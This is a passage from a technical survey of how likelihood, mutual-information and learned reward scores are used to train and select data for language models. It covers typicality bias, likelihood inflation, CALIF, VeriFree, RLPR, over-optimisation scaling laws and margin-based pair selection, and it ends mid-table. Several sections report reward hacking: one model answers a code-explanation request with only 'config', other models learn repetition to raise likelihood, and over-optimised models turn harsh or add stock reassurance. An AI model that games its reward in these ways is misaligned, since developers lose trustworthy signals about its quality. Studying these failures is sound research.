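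They then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. Any difference between the two cannot come from the raters, because both models learned from the same labels. With 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through.

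Training on more data narrowed the gap between the two models, which was small after about 100,000 pairs from another collection. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after the same number of pairs. Two public models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a large gap, but their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

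The same contrast between achievement and relationships appeared in the log-probabilities of the Llama and Gemma models before any reward training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues also measured it by treating one model as if preference training had produced it from the other. The log-ratio of their probabilities is then an implicit reward. Used directly, this ratio gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would write. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

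score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

If p is 0.10 and q is 0.50 for "Freedom", the score is their mean, 0.3, times the log-ratio, 1.61, which gives 0.48. A junk token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a much larger log-ratio, 6.9, but its score is close to zero. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" ranked first among about 85,500 shared tokens and "Love" ranked second from last. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested.

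A reward model with a scalar head therefore still depends on the probabilities its base model learned. However, the experiments cover only one-word answers, and they cannot show which base model is closer to the raters' values.

### Typical wording in the labels

Raters may themselves prefer text that a language model finds predictable. In that case likelihood would agree with their labels for a reason other than quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and describe the reward learned from raters as

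r(q, a) = true quality + α log P_base(a | q) + noise

A positive α means that raters prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and tested whether the answer with the higher average log-probability per token also had the higher helpfulness rating.

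The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with those from GLM 4.5, so the tendency is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The effect on any single choice is modest. If 0.57 applies to the per-token average in a Bradley–Terry model, an answer whose average is 1.0 higher, which is a large difference, wins with probability σ(0.57), or 64%. The average gap of 0.35 that Li found with a 7-billion-parameter chat model in plain text would give only 55%.

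Likelihood is a weak proxy for preference when two answers are equally correct. Its agreement with human labels also overstates how well it measures quality, because familiar wording raises likelihood and raters partly favor it too. A fluent answer that repeats a common misconception could therefore receive both a higher likelihood score and a better human label.

The positive coefficient is good evidence that raters favour typical answers, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so, because answers matched on correctness can still differ in other ways. The more predictable answer may be clearer or better organised, which would give raters good reason to find it more helpful. A coarse correctness rating can also hide differences in accuracy. Length could also explain the coefficient, since later tokens in a long answer tend to be easier to predict and the equation has no term for length.

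Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that this preference makes chat models repeat themselves. Putting their reward into the earlier formula for the best model under a KL penalty gives

P*(a | q) ∝ P_base(a | q)^γ × exp( true quality / β ), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose the only possible answers are two equally good jokes with base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If γ is 2, training changes their probabilities to 0.69 and 0.31, so the more typical joke becomes more common even though it is no better.

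The measured α can't be used directly in this formula, because the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the sum over the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the sum. With β = 0.1, this gives a γ of 1.06, compared with 1.57 for answers of ten tokens. By this calculation, typicality bias would affect short jokes much more than long explanations.

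*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's outputs can also be more varied than the text it is meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

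## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score

Ranking accuracy measures how well a score orders existing answers. Searching for the highest-scoring answer, or training a model to raise the score, can also produce answers unlike any in the test, and a small bias in the score can then determine which answers are favored.

### The most probable translation is often empty

Machine translation gave an early and extreme example. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible output, and software usually looks for a probable one by beam search, which extends a few partial translations token by token and drops the rest. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) instead used an exact search for the most probable translation. This is feasible because every extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities, so the search can drop a partial translation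 once its sum falls below that of a finished one.

For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the translation model's most probable German translation was empty. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was 2.1 with exact search and 30.3 with beam search. Beam search avoided returning empty translations because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

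If a model gives stopping immediately a probability of only 1 in 10,000, a 20-token translation has a higher summed log-probability than an empty one only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is above 0.63. For a 40-token translation, the threshold is 0.79. This is consistent with Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that the most probable translation was almost always empty for source sentences longer than 40 tokens.

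Dividing by length recovered most of the lost quality. On a subset of the sentences, exact search had a BLEU score of 27.2 with the sum and 36.4 with the mean. Beam search with the sum scored 37.0. So even at roughly the right length, the highest-scoring translation was not reliably the best. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) describes a case in which the empty translation ranked first and the best translation ranked tenth.

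The exact search with the mean covered only a limited range of lengths, for instance up to 1.2 times the length of the source sentence, so it could not find the long, repetitive texts that can score highly under a mean.

### Likelihood inflation

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on requests with added constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. When the reward depended only on the program's check, the models learned to meet the constraints and neglect the requests. For example, one model was asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, and its entire answer was "config".

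Bayes' theorem shows what this reward leaves out. For a request q, a constraint c and an answer a,

P(a | q, c) ∝ P(c | a, q) × P(a | q)

The program stands in for the first factor, which is high when the answer meets the constraint. Nothing stands in for the second, the probability of the answer given the request alone. Yoon and colleagues therefore added a bonus for it, using a frozen copy of the starting model:

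bonus = 0.1 × exp( mean log P_ref(a | q) )

An answer received the bonus only if it met at least one constraint. The table shows the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Reward | Constraint score | Rated quality | Mean log-likelihood | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Program's verdict | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
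| Verdict plus likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Verdict plus bonus within a range | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| The same without the lower limit | 43.0 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| The same without the upper limit | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Answers were far more predictable, and worse, after training with the likelihood bonus than after training on the program's verdict alone. The model had learned to repeat itself, and the share of two-token sequences that were distinct fell from 71% in the starting model's answers to 18% after training with the bonus.

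The bonus provided only a tiny incentive. At the average log-likelihoods in the table, it rises from about 0.02 to 0.05, while the program's verdict contributes up to 1 to the reward. But the training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If all the answers meet the constraints equally well, differences in the bonus alone determine which ones training reinforces, however small those differences are.

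The remedy, called CALIF, gives a fixed bonus to answers whose likelihood falls within a range, instead of rewarding every increase in likelihood. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraint and once without it. The mean log-likelihoods of these two answers, both computed from the request alone, set the lower and upper limits of the range.

Suppose the limits are −1.5 and −1.0, and an answer meets every constraint. If its mean log-likelihood is −2.0, it receives 1.0, the reward for passing the program's check, with no bonus. At −1.2 it receives 1.1. At −0.6 it receives 0, because an answer more predictable than the model's natural reply probably became so through repetition. The last two rows of the table show that both limits are necessary, because the model became terse without the lower one and wordy without the upper one.

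Across five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, CALIF raised the average constraint score from 27.0 to 34.6, while quality barely changed, from 4.5 to 4.6. Training on the program's verdict alone raised the constraint score to 44.9 but lowered quality to 3.0. On three other instruction-following tests, CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the verdict alone beat them in 14.

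Yoon and colleagues used language models to rate quality, so the models' preferences may affect the size of these differences. The collapse into repetition is too large for those preferences to explain. CALIF assumes that the starting model already answers the plain request well. If it does not, the upper limit could withhold the reward from a better answer that is more predictable.

### Scoring a fixed reference answer

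Likelihood inflation is possible because the model writes the text being scored. For questions with a known answer, developers can prevent this by scoring a reference answer from the dataset instead. After the model writes its reasoning, the software replaces its final answer with the reference answer, and the reward depends on how probable the reference answer is after that reasoning. Repetition then raises the reward only if it makes the reference answer more probable.

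Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derive this reward, which they call VeriFree, from the usual one for mathematics. A checker gives 1 if the model's answer a equals the reference answer a* and 0 otherwise. After reasoning z, the expected reward is

Σₐ P(a | q, z) × [1 if a = a*, otherwise 0] = P(a* | q, z)

If a model would write the right answer 80% of the time after a given piece of reasoning, a checker scores that reasoning 1 or 0 depending on which answer is sampled, while VeriFree scores it 0.8 every time. The two training objectives are the same on average, but VeriFree's is less noisy.

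The equality holds only when the answer has a single correct wording. If the reference is "8/5", VeriFree gives the model no credit for the probability it assigns to "1.6". This is another case of surface form competition. In a test on mathematics problems, adding equivalent wordings to the data improved results slightly.

Zhou and colleagues compared VeriFree with training against a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model that judges whether an answer matches the reference. VeriFree raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with the judge raised it to 65.9%. At 1.7 billion parameters, VeriFree reached 46.9% and the judge-based method 47.0%. VeriFree therefore did about as well without the extra model, but the training data contained only reference answers of fewer than seven tokens.

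Longer references are harder to score because their probability is the product of their token probabilities. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three tokens. Raising the first token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05, with the others fixed at 0.7 and 0.9, multiplies the product by five but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. *RLPR* uses the mean as the reward so that one unexpected synonym cannot dominate it.

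Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 41.4% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems. Training with the mean as the reward raised its accuracy to 55.4%, while training with the sequence likelihood lowered it to 33.5%. The training data had no seven-token limit, which helps explain why the likelihood reward failed here but worked for Zhou and colleagues.

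RLPR averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for a rule-based checker, 52.0% for a method with a trained judge and 49.4% for VeriFree. The differences among the first three are small. Yu and colleagues ran VeriFree themselves, on a model for which VeriFree's developers had not published results.

RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. The difference resembles PMI, but with the reasoning in place of the question and probabilities in place of their logarithms. Removing this step lowered TheoremQA accuracy by 2.7 points. The reason is not obvious, because the subtracted score is the same for every attempt at a question. Subtracting it would not affect an algorithm that compares only those attempts, except where setting negative results to zero removes differences between poor attempts.

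### Probability and log-probability

When reference answers are long, a model can learn from a log-probability reward but gets almost no signal from a probability reward. Suppose a 100-token proof has a log-probability of −100, and better reasoning raises it to −99. The log-probability reward increases by 1, while the probability reward increases by only about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Zhou and colleagues argued against using the log-probability of the reference answer as the reward. Besides rewarding the reasoning, these methods also train the model directly to write the reference answer. VeriFree weights this direct training by the probability of the reference answer, so it is weak after bad reasoning. With a log-probability reward, it always has full weight, which could teach the model to write the reference answer, 6, even after reasoning that ends with "a total of 7 apples".

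*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) tested the alternatives on short and long answers. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, which contains competition problems with short answers, and NuminaProof, which contains written proofs. A lower perplexity means the model gives the reference answer a higher probability.

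| Training reward | MATH, most likely answer | MATH, sampled answer | MATH perplexity | Proof perplexity | Reasoning tokens before a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 3.62 | 474 |
| Exact match | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | – | – |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Mean token probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 | 3.05 | 9 |
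| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 3.04 | 9 |
| Imitation of the answers, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 | 3.04 | 5 |

On MATH, all four rewards gave similar accuracy when the model wrote its most likely answer, so the feared mismatch did little visible harm. Log-probability gave lower accuracy than the others when the model sampled its answers at random. It very heavily penalises giving the reference answer a probability near zero, so the model keeps some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

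The model learned nothing from the probability reward on proofs, as expected from the arithmetic. It did learn from the log-probability reward, but it almost stopped reasoning and ended up performing about as well as a model trained by plain imitation. Before training, longer reasoning tended to come with a lower log-probability for the reference answer, which may have started the shortening. Penalties for short reasoning kept the reasoning longer but made the results worse.

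Kwiatkowski and colleagues present log-probability as the only reward that works in every setting, but on long answers it only matched imitation and used more compute. They also measured proofs only by perplexity, which is nearly what training optimised, so the table doesn't show whether the model writes better proofs. They note that Tang and colleagues had earlier beaten imitation on long answers with a related reward, after training for about ten times as long.

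*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) compared a log-probability reward with a less dense right-or-wrong reward by training on a mixture of general and mathematical questions. Both rewards gave an average accuracy of 31.5% on mathematics and science tests. On four general-knowledge tests, the log-probability reward gave 36.4% and the right-or-wrong reward gave 34.6%.

### Training on mutual information

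Mutual information can also serve as a training objective. The main methods reward an answer for its PMI with something other than the question, chosen because the answer should depend on it.

SAMI, which Fränken and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, uses a constitution, meaning a short list of written principles. For one request, the method collects answers written under several constitutions and compares the log-probability of each answer under each constitution. Training makes the matching combinations more probable than the mismatched ones. For an answer a written under constitution c, the quantity that rises is in essence

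log [ P(a | q, c) / average of P(a | q, c′) over the sampled constitutions c′ ]

This is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the answer and the constitution, conditional on the request. Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −20 under "be concise" and −22 under "be thorough". The ratio of its probability under "be concise" to its average probability under the two constitutions is 1.76. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.57, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two constitutions.

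SAMI requires no preference labels. *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024) compared it with DPO and with plain imitation, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model trained on answers from the instruction-tuned version. GPT-4 judged which answers followed the principles better, and SAMI won 57.5% of comparisons with DPO and 58.2% with imitation. These leads are modest, given that SAMI trains the model to follow the principles. The objective has no term for quality, so an answer could score well just by containing the phrase "Here is a concise reply", much as an answer that repeats the question scores well under PMI.

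InfoPO does use preference labels. Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, maximise the mutual information between an answer and its label, chosen or rejected, given the prompt. They show that the DPO loss follows from one standard lower bound on this quantity, and they switch to another bound, which gives

loss = −log P(chosen | q) + P(rejected | q) / P_ref(rejected | q)

InfoPO addresses a side effect of DPO. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, each measured relative to the reference model. Training can therefore lower the loss while making the chosen answer less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. This happens partly because the two answers share words. DPO pushes the two log-probabilities in opposite directions with equal strength, whereas InfoPO pushes the rejected answer less as it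 becomes less probable. Once the rejected answer is a tenth as probable as under the reference model, the push on it is a tenth as strong as at the start.

That ratio is computed over the whole answer, so it depends on length too. If training lowers every token's log-probability by 0.05, the ratio is 0.37 for a 20-token answer but 0.00005 for a 200-token one. By this formula, InfoPO soon reduces to imitating the chosen answer when the rejected answer is long.

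Xiao and colleagues report that InfoPO gets better results than earlier preference methods on seven benchmarks with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and that the gains are largest on reasoning. They say that InfoPO prevents the chosen answers from becoming less probable, but their training curves for Mistral show that the probability still falls, though less than with DPO.

Piao and Park apply a similar idea to single tokens. For each token of the model's reasoning, they subtract its log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability when the prompt also contains the right answer. Tokens that the answer makes more probable get more of the credit for a good result. Adding this adjustment to the log-probability reward raised average accuracy from 31.5% to 34.0% on mathematics and science and from 36.4% to 37.0% on general knowledge. The adjustment could destabilise training unless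 they limited its size and stopped it from reversing the direction of an update.

### Over-optimisation of reward models

Learned rewards measure quality more directly, but they are accurate only for answers resembling their training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the standard account of what follows from this limitation. The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label preference pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the gold model's score.

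The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score's gain followed one curve for best-of-N sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

gain with best-of-N = d × (α − β d)

gain with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β ln d)

The coefficients are fitted separately for each method. α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5. Choosing the best of N answers gives a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, so reaching that peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Choosing the best of 16 gives only d = 1.35.

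Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline. A penalty on KL divergence did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked much like stopping training early. The language models were small by current standards, and the gold score came from another model rather than from people, so the curves are better evidence for the general pattern than for where the peak lies today.

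Yoon and colleagues found something similar in 2026 when a program computed the reward. A strong enough KL penalty brought quality back to the starting level of 3.98, but the constraint score was then 23.0, barely above the initial 22.2. The penalty protected quality mainly by limiting how much training changed the model. CALIF, which changes the reward instead, reached a constraint score of 28.8 at about the same quality.

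Larger systems also have this problem, as the collapsed training run in *R-Align* illustrates. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, answer lengths were steadier under the larger reward model, which fits the older finding on size. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Huang and colleagues that selecting answers with an imperfect reward model allows the same exploitation, even without further training. Removing the separate reward model does not help either, as Chen and colleagues showed when their win rate fell late in DPO training.

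Another remedy is to cap the reward a model can get from the learned score. Yoon and colleagues tried language-model judges in place of the likelihood range and gave the same fixed bonus to any answer rated above the judge's average, however high the rating.

Training an 8-billion-parameter model with the stronger judge (30 billion parameters) gave a quality score of 5.43 and a constraint score of 26.9, compared with 5.23 and 29.8 for CALIF. When the model judged its own answers, quality was only 4.64. The judges used the same instructions as the final quality rating, which should favour them, yet CALIF did better on most of the other tests. A likelihood score with suitable limits can therefore compete with a learned score as a training reward, at least when a program checks part of the task.

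### Shared and separate failures

Random error in a score would not by itself make quality fall. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above the mean then has an expected quality 1 point above the mean, and an answer that scores 4 points above has an expected quality 2 points above. Half of each gain in score is error, but selecting for higher scores still raises quality. Quality falls only if some kind of bad answer systematically earns a high score and training makes that kind more common.

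In experiments, training to raise likelihood or a learned reward has produced such answers. Mutual-information objectives can fail in the same way because they reward a relationship rather than quality, though the results for SAMI and InfoPO don't include a comparable collapse. Length can distort all three kinds of score in different ways.

Other failures are each specific to one family of scores. Rewarding the likelihood of a model's own text can encourage repetition, because repeated text is predictable. Using the raw probability of a reference answer gives a reward that vanishes on long answers. Mutual information can reward an answer for displaying its source, whether a question or a constitution. Only scores trained on preference labels, including the implicit reward and InfoPO, can pick up the annotators' mistakes, and a KL penalty cannot correct those.

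## Selecting and labelling preference data with these scores

Developers also use scores to produce training data. They can use a score to decide which of two answers to label as chosen, or which labelled pairs to train on. Researchers test these uses by training one model on the resulting data and another on different data, then comparing the two models.

### Soft labels from two probabilities

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early large-scale use of labels made by a language model. People judged which answer was more helpful in 135,296 comparisons, but a "feedback model" supplied all 182,831 harmlessness labels. Its prompt contained a conversation, one of 16 written principles, two answers marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". The researchers took the log-probabilities of the two options and rescaled the probabilities to add up to one.

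Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.5 for (A) and −1.3 for (B). The probabilities, 0.61 and 0.27, rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. The result is a soft label, p = 0.69, where a hard label would give A the full 1. The Bradley–Terry loss extends to soft labels:

loss = −p log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) log σ(r_B − r_A)

The loss is lowest when the reward gap is log(p / (1 − p)), as with a split vote among people. Here that gap is 0.8, the difference between the two log-probabilities, so a soft label conveys the feedback model's confidence as well as its choice.

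Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, though the researchers describe this as a qualitative finding. They suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, the reasoning usually committed to one option, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Limiting the probabilities to 40–60% worked better than limiting them to 20–80%. By the formula above, the stricter limit keeps the ideal reward gap below 0.41.

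Scoring an answer's option letter keeps answer length out of the formula, but the feedback model may still score long answers higher, or whichever answer comes first. Training for too long on these labels caused over-optimisation, in which some chat models became overly harsh or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts.

Many developers now score single answers instead. They sample several answers to a prompt from the model they want to train, score each with a reward model, and take the highest and lowest as chosen and rejected. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes ranking by a reward model as typical of preference datasets. Developers also still use language models to compare answers, with more safeguards. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give each pair to several strong models, with the two answers in random order,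 together with similar pairs that people have labelled. They sample each model's verdict repeatedly, then merge the verdicts across models.

### How learnable the labels are

Developers can also measure how much a model can learn from a set of labels. If someone encrypts every text in a dataset, the texts still contain the same information about their labels, so the mutual information does not change. A model that cannot decrypt them can no longer use it, however. V-information measures only the information that a given family of models, V, can use. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extend it to single examples. Their pointwise V-information (PVI) for an input x with label y is

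PVI(x → y) = log₂ P_with(y | x) − log₂ P_without(y)

The first probability comes from a model fine-tuned on inputs and labels, and the second from a copy fine-tuned on the labels with an empty input. PVI has the same form as PMI, and its average over a dataset is the V-information, just as the average PMI is the mutual information. Fine-tuning the second model avoids a weakness of PMI, which depends on how a model without this fine-tuning responds to an empty prompt.

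For a preference pair, the label can be "the first answer is better". If the order is random, the second model gives this a probability of 0.5, so

PVI = 1 + log₂ P_with(label | pair)

A label with a probability of 0.9 has a PVI of 0.85 bits, and one with a probability of 0.2 has a PVI of −1.32 bits. When the first model is a Bradley–Terry reward model, the probability is σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Ranking pairs by PVI then gives the same order as ranking them by reward gap, and PVI is negative exactly when the reward model scores the rejected answer higher.

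Negative PVI values can indicate labelling errors. Ethayarajh and colleagues found mislabelled sentences among the lowest-scoring examples in CoLA, a test of grammaticality. But a low value may also mean the example is hard for the particular model used. PVI values from different models correlated at only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, compared with more than 0.80 on an easier dataset.

A high PVI does not show that a label is right either. In a dataset of hate speech, 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information that a model could use to predict the labels. A developer could run the same kind of test on preference data by showing a model only which answer is longer. On the WebGPT pairs, where people chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, length would provide about 0.01 bits of usable information out of a possible 1. On the RLCD pairs, where the longer answer was chosen 63.1%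 of the time, it would provide about 0.05 bits. *Data Checklist* (2024) presents a set of such tests based on V-information.

### Choosing examples by difficulty

The instruction-following difficulty score (IFD) comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*. It selects examples for ordinary training on questions and answers, before any preference training. An answer's loss is its mean negative log-probability per token, and IFD divides the loss given the question by the loss without it. Both means have the same number of tokens, so the length cancels:

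IFD = log P(a | q) / log P(a)

In the headache example, the generic answer B has an IFD of 16.0/24.0, or 0.67, and the specific answer C has 21.6/45.6, or 0.47. The method discards answers that score above 1, where the question makes the answer less probable, and keeps the highest-scoring of the rest, so it would keep B.

This follows from how IFD relates to PMI:

IFD = 1 − PMI / (−log P(a))

The divisor is the upper limit on PMI. C's PMI reaches 53% of its limit and B's reaches 33%, so the question helps less with B relative to its limit, and B counts as harder under IFD. The rule is meant to find answers the model has yet to learn, on the assumption that every answer in the collection is worth imitating. B's higher difficulty is therefore no reason to think it is better advice.

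Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model briefly on 1,000 examples, used it to score the rest, and trained a new model on the top 5%. Three people compared the new model's answers with those of a model trained on the full dataset. By majority vote, the new model won 49 of 100 comparisons, lost 26 and tied 25. Low-IFD examples gave the worst results of all the selection methods. Choosing examples by high loss alone did much worse than using the full dataset, so the division in the IFD score matters.

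The gains did not extend to every test. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 41.7% to 36.5%. On a second dataset, the model trained on the top 10% won 37 human comparisons and lost 31, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The type of task explains much of the selection. High scores went mostly to requests such as "write a story", and low scores to requests such as "rewrite this sentence", whose answers repeat most of the question. Answer D, the echo, has the lowest IFD in the headache example (0.40) for the same reason. Stories also tend to be longer than edited sentences, which may have given the selected data an advantage in comparisons where judges favour length.

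*T-SHIRT* (2025) calls IFD a well-established measure of quality. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses a later version of IFD that divides perplexities instead of losses. For an answer of n tokens, this ratio equals exp(−PMI/n). B scores 0.61 and C scores 0.14, so this version also keeps B.

### Large margins or small ones

The usual filter for preference data is the margin, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared margins from a reward model, an implicit reward and IFD. It selected 2,000 pairs with each rule and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each set with DPO. The table shows win rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

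| Pairs selected | Summaries (TL;DR) | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest reward-model margin | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Largest implicit-reward margin | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit-reward margin near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit-reward margin | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Largest IFD margin | 1.8% | 11.3% | 72.1% |
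| IFD margin near zero | 41.3% | 90.0% | 83.6% |
| Most negative IFD margin | 55.3% | 64.5% | 54.5% |
| Reward-model and implicit margins combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Neither learned score was reliable alone. Choosing the pairs with the largest reward-model margins did no better than random selection on dialogue, and choosing those with the largest implicit-reward margins did worse than random on summaries. No range of IFD margins worked well on all three datasets, so comparing how strongly the question predicts each answer evidently helps little in choosing pairs for preference training.

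The combined rule, BeeS, converts each margin into an estimated probability that the label is right. For two sources, it computes

p = p₁p₂ / ( p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) )

Two estimates of 0.9 combine to give 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.2 give only 0.69, so a pair needs a high estimate from both scores to rank near the top. The formula assumes that the scores make independent errors. The two margins were only weakly correlated on UltraFeedback, whereas implicit-reward margins from models of different sizes agreed closely, so combining those would have added less.

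An 8-billion-parameter base model trained on 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs selected by BeeS, a tenth of the data, had a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 19.1%, compared with 15.3% when trained on all the data. Correcting for answer length reduced the lead from 3.8 points to 2.2, and also reduced it in two of the other three settings, so some of the benefit may come from longer answers.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite rule. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit-reward margin, because the slope of the DPO loss is steeper there. In DPO training on four datasets, their selection beat the full data in seven of eight win-rate comparisons, though the narrowest win was 17.9% to 17.8%. When they trained reward models, the full data gave the higher RewardBench total on three of the four datasets.

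Their argument about the slope has a gap because the margins come from a separate model that selects the data, while the slope depends on the margin of the model in training. DPO training starts from the reference model, so every pair initially has a margin of zero and gets the same weight. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) makes this point about margins in rubric scores, and it applies equally here. Small margins in one model could still predict which pairs remain hard for another, but that needs separate evidence.

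Qi and colleagues also rank margins by numerical value, so the most negative come first, but Deng and colleagues found such pairs the most harmful. This conflict may be partly due to the models used to select the pairs. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 pairs from the dataset being scored, so a negative margin marks a pair that contradicts the dataset's usual pattern. Qi and colleagues used an existing preference-trained model, and its negative margins may reflect a difference in preferences rather than a labelling error.

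Other work mostly supports caution about hard pairs. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) defines difficulty by loss on held-out data and reports that overly difficult examples lowered win rates by 9.4%. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) argues from theory that DPO converges faster on pairs with large, consistent margins.

The best cutoff probably varies by dataset. *ξ-DPO*, whose training loss limits the influence of pairs with large margins, needed different limits for datasets with narrow and wide score gaps. A limit that was too high for the narrow-gap data led to repetitive text. A stricter filter also changes the size and makeup of the dataset. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the minimum rubric gap from one point to five cut the data from 148,764 pairs to 1,815. The share of pairs whose chosen answer came from a stronger teacher model rose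 from about 30% to between 35% and 38%.

### Agreement between reward models

Liu and colleagues first built about a million preference pairs over eight rounds. People checked some of the labels, and language models, guided by those checks, supplied the others. In each round, the researchers searched for new pairs similar to those that the current reward model ranked wrongly. They then filtered 40 million existing preference pairs and kept 26 million.

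They then filtered the remaining pairs automatically. Pairs passed if the best reward model so far agreed with their labels, and language-model judges decided the others. A second filter used a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. To pass, a label had to agree with this model and with either the judges or the best reward model.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The amount of data alone did not produce this gain. In an earlier version of the experiment, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the model trained on the small starting set alone.

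The new reward model also gave better results in training. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model averaged 33.2 on four chat tests before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with the new reward model raised the average to 40.9. With the same developer's older reward models, the average rose to 34.4 (27 billion parameters) or fell to 31.6 (8 billion).

### How a filter passes on its bias

A biased score can distort a dataset even if every label that survives the filter is correct. Suppose the longer answer is better in 50 of 100 correctly labelled pairs, and a score that favours length agrees with 45 of those 50 labels but only 30 of the other 50. Removing the pairs where the score and label disagree leaves 75, and the longer answer is the chosen one in 60% of them. A reward model trained on these pairs can then lower its loss by favouring length. If the score had assigned the labels,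 it would have chosen the longer answer in 65 of the 100 pairs, and 20 of those choices would have been wrong.

A second score helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Liu and colleagues had people judge samples of the pairs that various filters would keep and samples of the pairs whose labels they would reverse.

| Reward models used as the filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with reversed labels |
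|---|---|---|
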